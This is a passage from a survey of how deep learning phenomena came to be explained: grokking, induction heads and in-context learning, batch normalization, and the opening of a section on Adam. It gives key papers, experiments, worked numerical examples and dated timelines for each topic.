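The full theorem covers any target that the linear model can represent exactly, given enough examples, enough features and sufficiently weak weight decay. One of their standard settings has 100 examples, 1,000 random features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For this setting, the formulas give at most about 1,500 steps for the training error to fall to 0.01, and at least about 12,000 for the test error. In experiments, the measured times varied with weight decay, initial weights and sample size as the formulas predicted. A nonlinear two-layer network showed the same trends, though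 the formulas do not give its step counts.

Other solvable models predict the grokking time. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites formulas for it based on sample size, regularization and the geometry of the problem. Luo and Gagné (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, derive how it changes with the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and confirm this in experiments. They picture memorizing solutions as a shell around a core of generalizing solutions, and calculate how long training takes to get from the shell to the core.

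The ridge regression proof does not capture two important aspects of the original experiments. Its model learns no features, so it cannot produce anything like the circle algorithm. In ridge regression, less data also widens the gap between fitting the training set and generalizing mainly because the model fits the training set sooner, whereas in the tables of Power and colleagues, the time to generalize itself rose steeply as data decreased. Xu's group also did not prove that grokking occurs in networks that pass from lazy to rich training.

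### Grokking in ordinary training

Grokking rarely appears unless researchers choose training conditions that produce it. Liu and colleagues produced it on MNIST by cutting the training set from 60,000 digits to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights. For movie reviews, they used 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the standard size, and the late improvement was still weaker than on arithmetic. With standard initial weights, networks trained on the reviews or on a set of molecules did not grok. Standard initial weights are usually small enough, and ordinary datasets large enough, for a network to generalize while it is fitting its training data.

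Test accuracy depends much more on the quality of the representation for arithmetic tables than for MNIST. A poor representation still gives about 95% accuracy on MNIST, which leaves little to gain later, but it gives only chance accuracy on modular addition.

There is little evidence of grokking in large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that grokking may appear only in very specific situations, but Xu's group cites three papers from 2024 and 2025 that report it in large language models. In one, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on an artificial set of facts, such as who a person's wife is and when she was born. The models learned only late to combine these facts and infer the birth year of that person's wife. Unlike in most other studies, more data did not shorten the delay. This shows that the architecture behind language models can grok on a task built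 for the purpose, but it does not show that grokking happens in ordinary pretraining. A large language model doesn't fit its whole training set, so the long standstill after a perfect fit can't occur for the model as a whole. It might still occur for particular facts or skills that appear often in the training text.

### Dates

- First sighting: by 2020, when Blanc and colleagues noted late generalization in matrix sensing and simplified shallow networks.
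- Recognition: May 2021, when Power and colleagues presented grokking at a workshop. Most of the response followed the preprint of January 2022, and counting from there would shorten each lag by about 0.7 years.
- Tested mechanism: October 2022, a lag of 1.4 years, when the *Omnigrok* experiments controlled the delay through the initial weights and weight decay. The representation theory of May 2022 had tested why networks generalize more than why they do so late.
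- Predictive account: open, with a lag of more than 5.5 years by December 2026. Formulas give the delay in ridge regression and other solvable models, but for ordinary networks they predict only how it varies with the training settings.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of more than 5.5 years. Most of the surviving explanations are compatible, but nobody has combined them into one account.

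## Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt with no change to its weights, while an induction head is a single component of the model that continues earlier patterns. People often treat the two as a single discovery. The paper that first described induction heads also explained how they work, in about as much detail as Nanda's group later gave for the modular addition network. Researchers still disagree about how much of in-context learning induction heads produce.

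### The ability

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights trained only to predict the next token. To test it on a task, they typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Across eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, the benefit of examples often grew with model size.

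GPT-2 had shown in-context learning in 2019, but with much weaker results. Brown's group left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

### The two-head circuit

An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query, a list of numbers from the current token, with a key from each earlier token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied very small transformers that had attention layers but none of the ordinary layers in between. In the two-layer models they found pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose the text so far is A B C A:

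1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from these records instead of from the tokens themselves. The query from the current A therefore matches the position that came after an A.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, B, and so raises the probability that the model will predict B next.

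| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Matches the current A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A (current) | C | no |

A model with one attention layer can't do this. Its head could find the earlier A, but the key at B would contain nothing about what came before B.

Elhage's group worked out the circuit from the network's weights and then checked it on random tokens repeated three times. Random text has no grammar or common phrases for the heads to use, but they still attended to the right positions. Some models use another method. There is evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

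### Evidence from 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from extra context. This differs from few-shot accuracy, the share of answers a model gets right after seeing examples.

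"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models during training. In those with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, within roughly the first five billion tokens of training. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. The ordinary one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

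The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would also make mechanisms other than induction heads possible. They therefore ran two kinds of intervention.

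In one, they changed the architecture so that each key was a trainable mixture of the keys for the current token and the one before it:

$$k_j \to \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer can contain an induction head. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

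In the other, they removed individual heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all of the loss gap came from induction heads. Removing them from small models with ordinary layers also reduced the gap. But ordinary layers can interact with attention, so Olsson's group treated this result as only suggestive about whether induction heads produce most of the effect. They graded their strongest evidence as follows:

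| Models | Size | That induction heads contribute | That they produce most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1 to 6 layers | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| With ordinary layers | 1 to 6 layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale | 13 million to 13 billion weights | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included no removal experiments for the full-scale models. Its timing evidence was also weaker for them than for small models, because it used only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. It did report suggestive heads in the largest model. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and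 whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed an explanation based on the training text. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so predicting it well requires working out what kind of document it is. In the paper's example, a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". On this account, the examples indicate a kind of text, such as a biography, in which nationalities follow names.

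If $\theta$ stands for the kind of text, which they call a concept, the prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 10%, and each example is four times as likely under it as under the alternatives. Its probability rises to 31% after one example, 88% after three and 99% after five.

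Xie's group proved that such a predictor approaches the lowest possible error as examples accumulate, if the concepts are different enough. The proof covers artificial documents in which a hidden state determines each token. The group then trained transformers on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts, and the models learned in context. Models trained on data from only one concept, or on data with random transitions between tokens, did not. So in this setting, the mixture of concepts is a cause of in-context learning.

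The trained models also failed when the prompt used a concept that was missing from the training data. The account therefore fits the recognition of familiar tasks better than the learning of new ones. It also assumes a model that fits its training data exactly, so it can't explain why accuracy rose from 81% to 85% when the models grew from 12 to 16 layers with no improvement in loss. It doesn't identify the computation inside a transformer either, and LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, scored 96% on the same test.

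### Gradient descent inside the network

Two groups proposed in late 2022 that a transformer might train a small model on the prompt's examples while processing the prompt. They studied linear regression, where each example is an input $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, and the network has to predict the answer for a new input $x_q$. If the small model starts with zero weights, one step of gradient descent on $N$ examples leads to the prediction

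$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

An attention head can compute this sum if its scores are the products $x_i\cdot x_q$ and it weights each answer $y_i$ in proportion to its score. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and a new input of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which continues the doubling pattern.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for an attention layer without the softmax. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems, and its predictions almost matched those of one gradient step. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that more standard transformers could carry out gradient descent or ridge regression. But when they trained a 16-layer transformer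 on noiseless examples, its predictions were much closer to the exact least-squares solution than to one step of gradient descent. The algorithm is in dispute even for regression, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope.

The more serious objection is that these networks trained on regression problems, whereas language models train on text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The two differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples, and they did not consistently match on three measures of performance. Von Oswald's group had expected their findings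 to explain only a limited part of the process.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for where a language model represents the task that the examples in its prompt demonstrate. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they recorded each attention head's average output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

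In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 448 heads, Todd's group picked the ten heads with the largest effects. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector. When the group added the vector to the network's internal values on prompts with no examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. They also noted that the vector triggers a procedure elsewhere in the network, but they did not explain that procedure.

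Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked heads by each property and studied the top 2% for each. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common. But heads that scored high on one property usually scored fairly high on the other, which complicated removal experiments.

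Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. But removing them while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, at least in models with over a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

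The result was different for the loss gap that Olsson's group had used. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the apparent contradiction came mainly from the choice of measure.

Function-vector heads don't fully explain how in-context learning develops during training either. In the seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early version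 of function-vector heads, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

### Why the circuit forms abruptly

The induction head can't match patterns until the previous-token head records, at each position, which token came before, and this information is of little use for copying until an induction head reads it. Training therefore does little to strengthen either head while the other is weak.

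A toy model shows how this leads to a sudden change. Suppose the strength of the copying is the product $ab$ of the two heads' strengths, its ideal value is 1, and both $a$ and $b$ start at 0.01. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. With very small steps of gradient descent on the squared error, $ab$ is still below 0.01 after 40% of the time it needs to reach 0.9. The loss has fallen by only about 2% at that point, but most of the remaining drop follows quickly.

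Bietti and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which some token pairs followed rules that held everywhere and others followed rules specific to one sequence. The network learned the general pairs quickly and developed an induction head more slowly. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, traced the sudden onset of in-context learning in a small attention-only network to three nested operations that the network learns one after another.

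Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea by holding chosen parts of a network's internal activity fixed throughout training. They identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the jump. These studies used small networks and artificial tasks, so they help explain a sudden change but don't predict when it will happen in a full-scale language model.

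### Findings from larger models in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work suggests that function-vector heads perform a more abstract kind of induction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and finds that their outputs can count as function vectors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy whole concepts spread over several tokens, as well as heads that copy single tokens. If these descriptions are accurate, Olsson's group was partly right to expect the copying mechanism to generalize, although the heads that matter most for few-shot tasks may not be the ones that copy random text.

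Literal copying is also more complicated than the A B C A example suggests. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can combine evidence from long and short matches, much as older statistical language models did. When the attention weights are very large, the circuit returns to strict matching.

Experiments on trained models still find that induction heads matter for particular tasks. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads impaired ordered recall more than removing random heads did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head hurt copying in eight small open models, but removing the non-attention layer at the same depth hurt it as much or more, so even copying does not depend on attention alone. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language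 Models* (2026) cites work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing the top induction heads significantly reduced performance on language and pattern-recognition tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results partly to heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. In the two modified models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text. Yin and Steinhardt had found roughly the same division.

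### A quick answer to a narrower question

Elhage's group found induction heads by reverse-engineering a small network, so they understood much of the mechanism before anyone had described the behavior as a puzzle. Olsson's group then looked for what the mechanism could explain. Grokking happened in the opposite order, with the strange learning curve observed first. The short lag for the induction circuit is therefore little evidence of how quickly researchers can explain a phenomenon they did not choose.

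Induction heads have a narrow definition that researchers can test with repeated random tokens. In-context learning covers any case where a model does better because of earlier text, including translation, trivia and regression, and researchers measure it in several ways. Each group tested its account in a setting that suited it. The accounts also partly explain different things. Xie's is about why training on documents produces the ability, the gradient descent account is about the calculation, and the function-vector account is about where the network represents the task. All three could be true of one model. A network might infer the task from its examples in a roughly Bayesian way and represent the result as a function vector, using heads that began as induction heads. Testing that would require applying all the accounts to the same models and tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did for two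 kinds of head.

### Dates

For the circuit:

- First sighting: December 2021, when Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer models.
- Recognition: March 2022, when Olsson and colleagues showed that the heads form abruptly in models of many sizes, together with a jump in the loss gap.
- Tested mechanism: March 2022, a lag of zero, since the same paper reported the experiments with altered keys and removed heads. A tested mechanism for the abruptness came later, by April 2024, a lag of 2.1 years.
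- Predictive account: open, with a lag of more than 4.7 years by December 2026. The theories of abrupt formation cover small networks on artificial data.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of more than 4.7 years. There is little dispute about how the basic circuit copies, but no agreed account of its formation in full-scale models.

For the ability:

- First sighting: 2019, with GPT-2.
- Recognition: May 2020, with the GPT-3 experiments of Brown and colleagues.
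- Tested mechanism: November 2021, a lag of 1.5 years, when Xie and colleagues proved their Bayesian account for artificial documents and removed the ability by changing the training data. Tests of components inside language models followed in March 2022 for the loss gap and October 2023 for few-shot tasks.
- Predictive account: open, with a lag of more than 6.5 years by December 2026.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of more than 6.5 years. Researchers have not combined the rival accounts or ruled out most of them.

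## Batch normalization

Batch normalization was introduced as a useful method, and its inventors published an explanation along with it, whereas grokking and double descent were first seen as odd curves that needed an explanation. Most researchers accepted the inventors' explanation for about three years, until experiments contradicted it.

### The operation

Take one neuron and its values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the $m$ examples in a batch. A batch normalization layer computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and then

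$$\hat x_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat x_i+\beta$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ like any other weights. If the four values in a batch are 1, 3, 3 and 9, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the normalized values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. With $\gamma=3$ and $\beta=4$, the layer returns the original numbers, so normalization doesn't limit what the network can represent.

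During training, the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. At test time the network uses fixed averages from training instead.

### The speed-up and its first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) added batch normalization to Inception, a Google image classifier with 13.6 million weights, and trained it on ImageNet.

| Version | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
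|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's main claim of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Those runs also used weaker weight decay, dropped another form of regularization and lowered the learning rate faster. Batch normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. But the original network could not use the higher learning rate, because its weights grew too large for the computer's number format.

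Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to reduced "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Later layers have to keep adjusting to this change, and fixing the inputs' mean and variance should reduce it. To check, they trained a small network on MNIST and tracked the inputs to a typical neuron in its last hidden layer. With batch normalization, these inputs drifted much less and the network learned faster. This doesn't show that the steadier inputs caused the faster learning, because no experiment varied the drift while holding everything else fixed.

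Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem in training deep networks, and proposes another way to remove it.

### The alchemy speech

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, accepted a Test of Time award at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for work with Benjamin Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience (Synced, 2017). Batch normalization was one of his main examples. He asked his listeners whether they would like to see evidence that it reduced internal covariate shift, or to know what internal covariate shift was.

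Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He compared using only methods that theorists understand to looking for lost keys under a street light. He thought the same attitude had led the field to neglect neural networks for over ten years, and he told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining.

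*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) objected that LeCun was partly arguing against things Rahimi had not said. The speakers' follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), supports this reading. They wanted better experiments more than additional theorems, and they did not want invention to slow down. They also regretted that Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice".

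LeCun was right about the history of batch normalization, which was useful for years without a correct explanation. But Rahimi's complaint was that people believed they already had one. In July 2018, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* made the same point, using internal covariate shift as its example of speculation that readers mistake for established fact.

### Adding the shift back

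In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (May 2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues reported the experiment that Rahimi had asked for. They trained three versions of a VGG image network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise after every normalization layer.

The noise was meant to restore the instability that batch normalization supposedly removes. At every training step, each neuron received a new random shift of up to 0.5 in either direction and a new random scaling factor between 1 and 1.25, with slight extra variation for each image. A normalized value of 1 might become 1.6 at one step and 0.7 at the next.

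The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain network. Yet the noisy network's internal distributions were less stable than the plain network's. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

A possible reply is that batch normalization may help a network tolerate shifts instead of preventing them, since the next normalization layer cancels some of the noise. That would differ from the 2015 theory that the distributions themselves had to be steady.

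Santurkar's group then tried a definition of the shift that was closer to what happens in training. For each layer, they compared the gradient $G$ at the start of a step with the gradient $G'$ after all the earlier layers had updated. The difference $\|G-G'\|$ measures how much the earlier layers' updates disturb the layer's own. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had at least as much shift as networks without it. In a 25-layer linear network, the version without batch normalization had almost no shift, while $G$ and $G'$ were nearly uncorrelated in the normalized version, which still trained far better.

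### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less when the weights move a given distance. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. At each stage of training, they moved different distances along the gradient and measured how much the gradient changed. Early in training, the change was nearly 100 times smaller with batch normalization.

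They also proved a bound for a single layer. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to a neuron's $m$ values in the plain network, and $\hat g$ the corresponding gradient with batch normalization, then

$$\|\hat g\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat x_i\Big)^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms come from the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch all the values together. The layer undoes any such change, so those parts drop out. In the batch of 1, 3, 3 and 9, with $\gamma=\sigma=3$, suppose $g$ is (1, 1, 1, 3). Its squared length is 12. The first subtracted term is 9 and the second is about 2.8, which leaves about 0.2.

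The proof compares two networks with identical weights at one moment and treats $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as constants. The bound also gets worse if $\gamma$ is larger than $\sigma$, though $\sigma$ tended to be large in the paper's networks. So the theorem makes the smoothing plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the measurements.

Networks that used other ways of rescaling the values had about as smooth a loss and trained about as well, even though their distributions shifted more than a plain network's. This is further evidence against the 2015 explanation. Santurkar's group concluded that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

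### Larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, posted within days of Santurkar's paper, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) asked how much of the benefit comes from higher learning rates. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, the network trained in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without normalization, they had to cut the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs and produced a less accurate network. At 0.0001, the normalized network did no better than the unnormalized one.

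They traced the limit on learning rates to the way activations, the values inside the network, grow from layer to layer. In the plain network, activations grew almost exponentially with depth even before training. During an update that made training diverge, they were orders of magnitude larger in the late layers than in the early ones. Batch normalization resets the scale at every layer, so the effect of one bad update can't grow with depth. If this is right, the reset should be needed at every step, and normalizing with statistics updated only every other batch did not allow high learning rates. A single normalization layer at the very end of the network gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy.

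In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) calculated that batch normalization lowers the largest eigenvalue of a matrix closely related to the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. They used this to predict the highest learning rate at which training converges, and their experiments supported the prediction.

### Only the direction of the weights matters

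Doubling all the weights that feed a neuron turns the batch 1, 3, 3, 9 into 2, 6, 6, 18, and the normalized values stay the same. The loss therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector $w$ but not on its length. Ioffe and Szegedy had noted this in 2015, and van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what it does to the learning rate. If the weights are twice as long, the gradient is half as large, so each step is half as long. A step half as long turns a vector twice as long by only a quarter as much. The effective learning rate is

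$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

Batch normalization automatically lowers the effective learning rate when steps are too large. Since changing the length of $w$ doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to $w$, and every step makes $w$ longer. If $w$ has length 1 and an oversized step has length 3, the new length is $\sqrt{10}$ and the effective learning rate falls to a tenth of its previous value. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proved that, with this adjustment, the gradient shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

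Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate from falling too far. It can't make the network's function simpler by shrinking the weights, because batch normalization keeps their length from affecting the output. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on test error. According to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), a ResNet without weight decay lost nine-tenths of its effective learning rate in the first 50 epochs, and the effective learning rate explained nearly all of the benefit of weight decay.

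Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, turned this into an exact result. They proved that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay $\lambda$ produces the same sequence of networks as training with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows exponentially. For plain SGD, the rate at step $t$ is

$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta\,(1-\lambda\eta)^{-2t-1}$$

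For a standard 32-layer ResNet trained with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and grows by 48% per epoch. After 20 epochs it is above 250, which would ruin training in an ordinary network. In this ResNet, the weights grow along with the rate and training continues normally. *Position* (2025) uses the same equivalence to test proposed measures of generalization. It increases the size of a network's weights without changing any prediction, so a measure that rises sharply as a result can't be tracking test error.

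In 2022 Lyu, Li and Arora connected this to the edge of stability. Weight decay shortens $w$, which raises the effective learning rate until the sharpness, measured with the length of $w$ held fixed, reaches the $2/\eta$ limit. The oscillations described earlier then move the weights toward flatter regions.

### Exploding gradients and networks without normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy had also hoped that batch normalization would keep gradients at a steady size as they pass back through the layers. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in deep fully connected networks it instead makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training, and that tuning the initial weights or the nonlinear function does not prevent this. Very deep versions can't be trained unless they have skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Bjorck's ResNet had such connections,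 so the benefits measured there are consistent with Yang's result but depend on the architecture.

Researchers have also tried to get the same benefits without normalizing. Bjorck's group cited work by Mishkin and Matas in which carefully chosen initial weights replaced batch normalization with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Choosing initial weights carefully does nothing about internal covariate shift once training begins.

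Transformers generally use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance over the values for a single token instead of over a batch. In March 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues, LeCun among them, published *Transformers without Normalization*. They replaced each normalization layer with the function

$$y = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

where $\alpha$ is a single trainable number. The tanh squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, an input of 1 gives 0.46 and an input of 10 gives almost exactly 1. Their transformers matched or beat the normalized ones on images and in language models with up to 70 billion weights. So a transformer doesn't need the mean and variance at all, though it may still need something that stops extreme values from passing through, which fits Bjorck's account.

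Theoretical work has moved to the details of scale-invariant training. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) seeks an exact law for when training with weight decay becomes unstable, and *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026) studies sudden late jumps in the loss. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) instead treats normalization as a limit on a network's capacity.

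The 2015 explanation has also remained in use since it was refuted. In July 2025, ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy's paper a Test of Time award, and the title of the award talk included the phrase "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on the talk, reports that Ioffe reviewed later research on why the method works. *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) still listed reduced covariate shift among the method's benefits.

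### Rivals or parts

Most of the surviving accounts describe one causal chain. Batch normalization stops activations from growing with depth and makes the loss smoother, which allows larger learning rates and therefore faster training. Scale invariance then adjusts the effective learning rate as training continues.

Researchers mainly disagree about whether batch normalization helps only by allowing larger learning rates. Bjorck's normalized network had no advantage at a matched rate. But Inception with batch normalization needed less than half the steps at an unchanged rate, and Santurkar's VGG also trained faster at the same rate of 0.1. A likely reason is that Bjorck matched the two networks at a tiny rate, where steps are so short that even a rough loss surface does little harm. Smoothness would matter more near the highest rate at which the plain network can train. Testing this would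 require comparing the two networks across the whole range of rates and several architectures, and measuring smoothness in each run.

### Dates

- First sighting: February 2015, when Ioffe and Szegedy reported the faster training.
- Recognition: December 2017, with Rahimi's speech, 2.8 years after the first sighting. A talk stands in for a paper here, because the explanation published with the method had kept most people from seeing a puzzle.
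- Tested mechanism: June 2018, a lag of 0.5 years, when Bjorck and colleagues matched the learning rates and traced the limit to growing activations. Withdrawn explanation: reduced internal covariate shift, from February 2015, which the noise experiment of May 2018 contradicted after 3.3 years.
- Predictive account: open, with a lag of 9 years by December 2026. Formulas predict the largest usable learning rate and the exact effect of weight decay, but none predicts how many steps batch normalization will save on a new network.
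- Settled: open, also with a lag of 9 years. The original explanation is out and the others mostly fit together, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

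## Adam, learning rate warmup and other recipes

Like batch normalization, Adam and learning rate warmup became standard before anyone could properly explain them. Kingma and Ba published Adam, the update rule used to train most large language models, with a convergence proof that turned out to be wrong. Warmup, which starts training with very small steps, first appeared in the literature on image networks as a brief remark about a single network.

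### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then updates the weight:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

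The suggested settings are $\eta=0.001$, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$.

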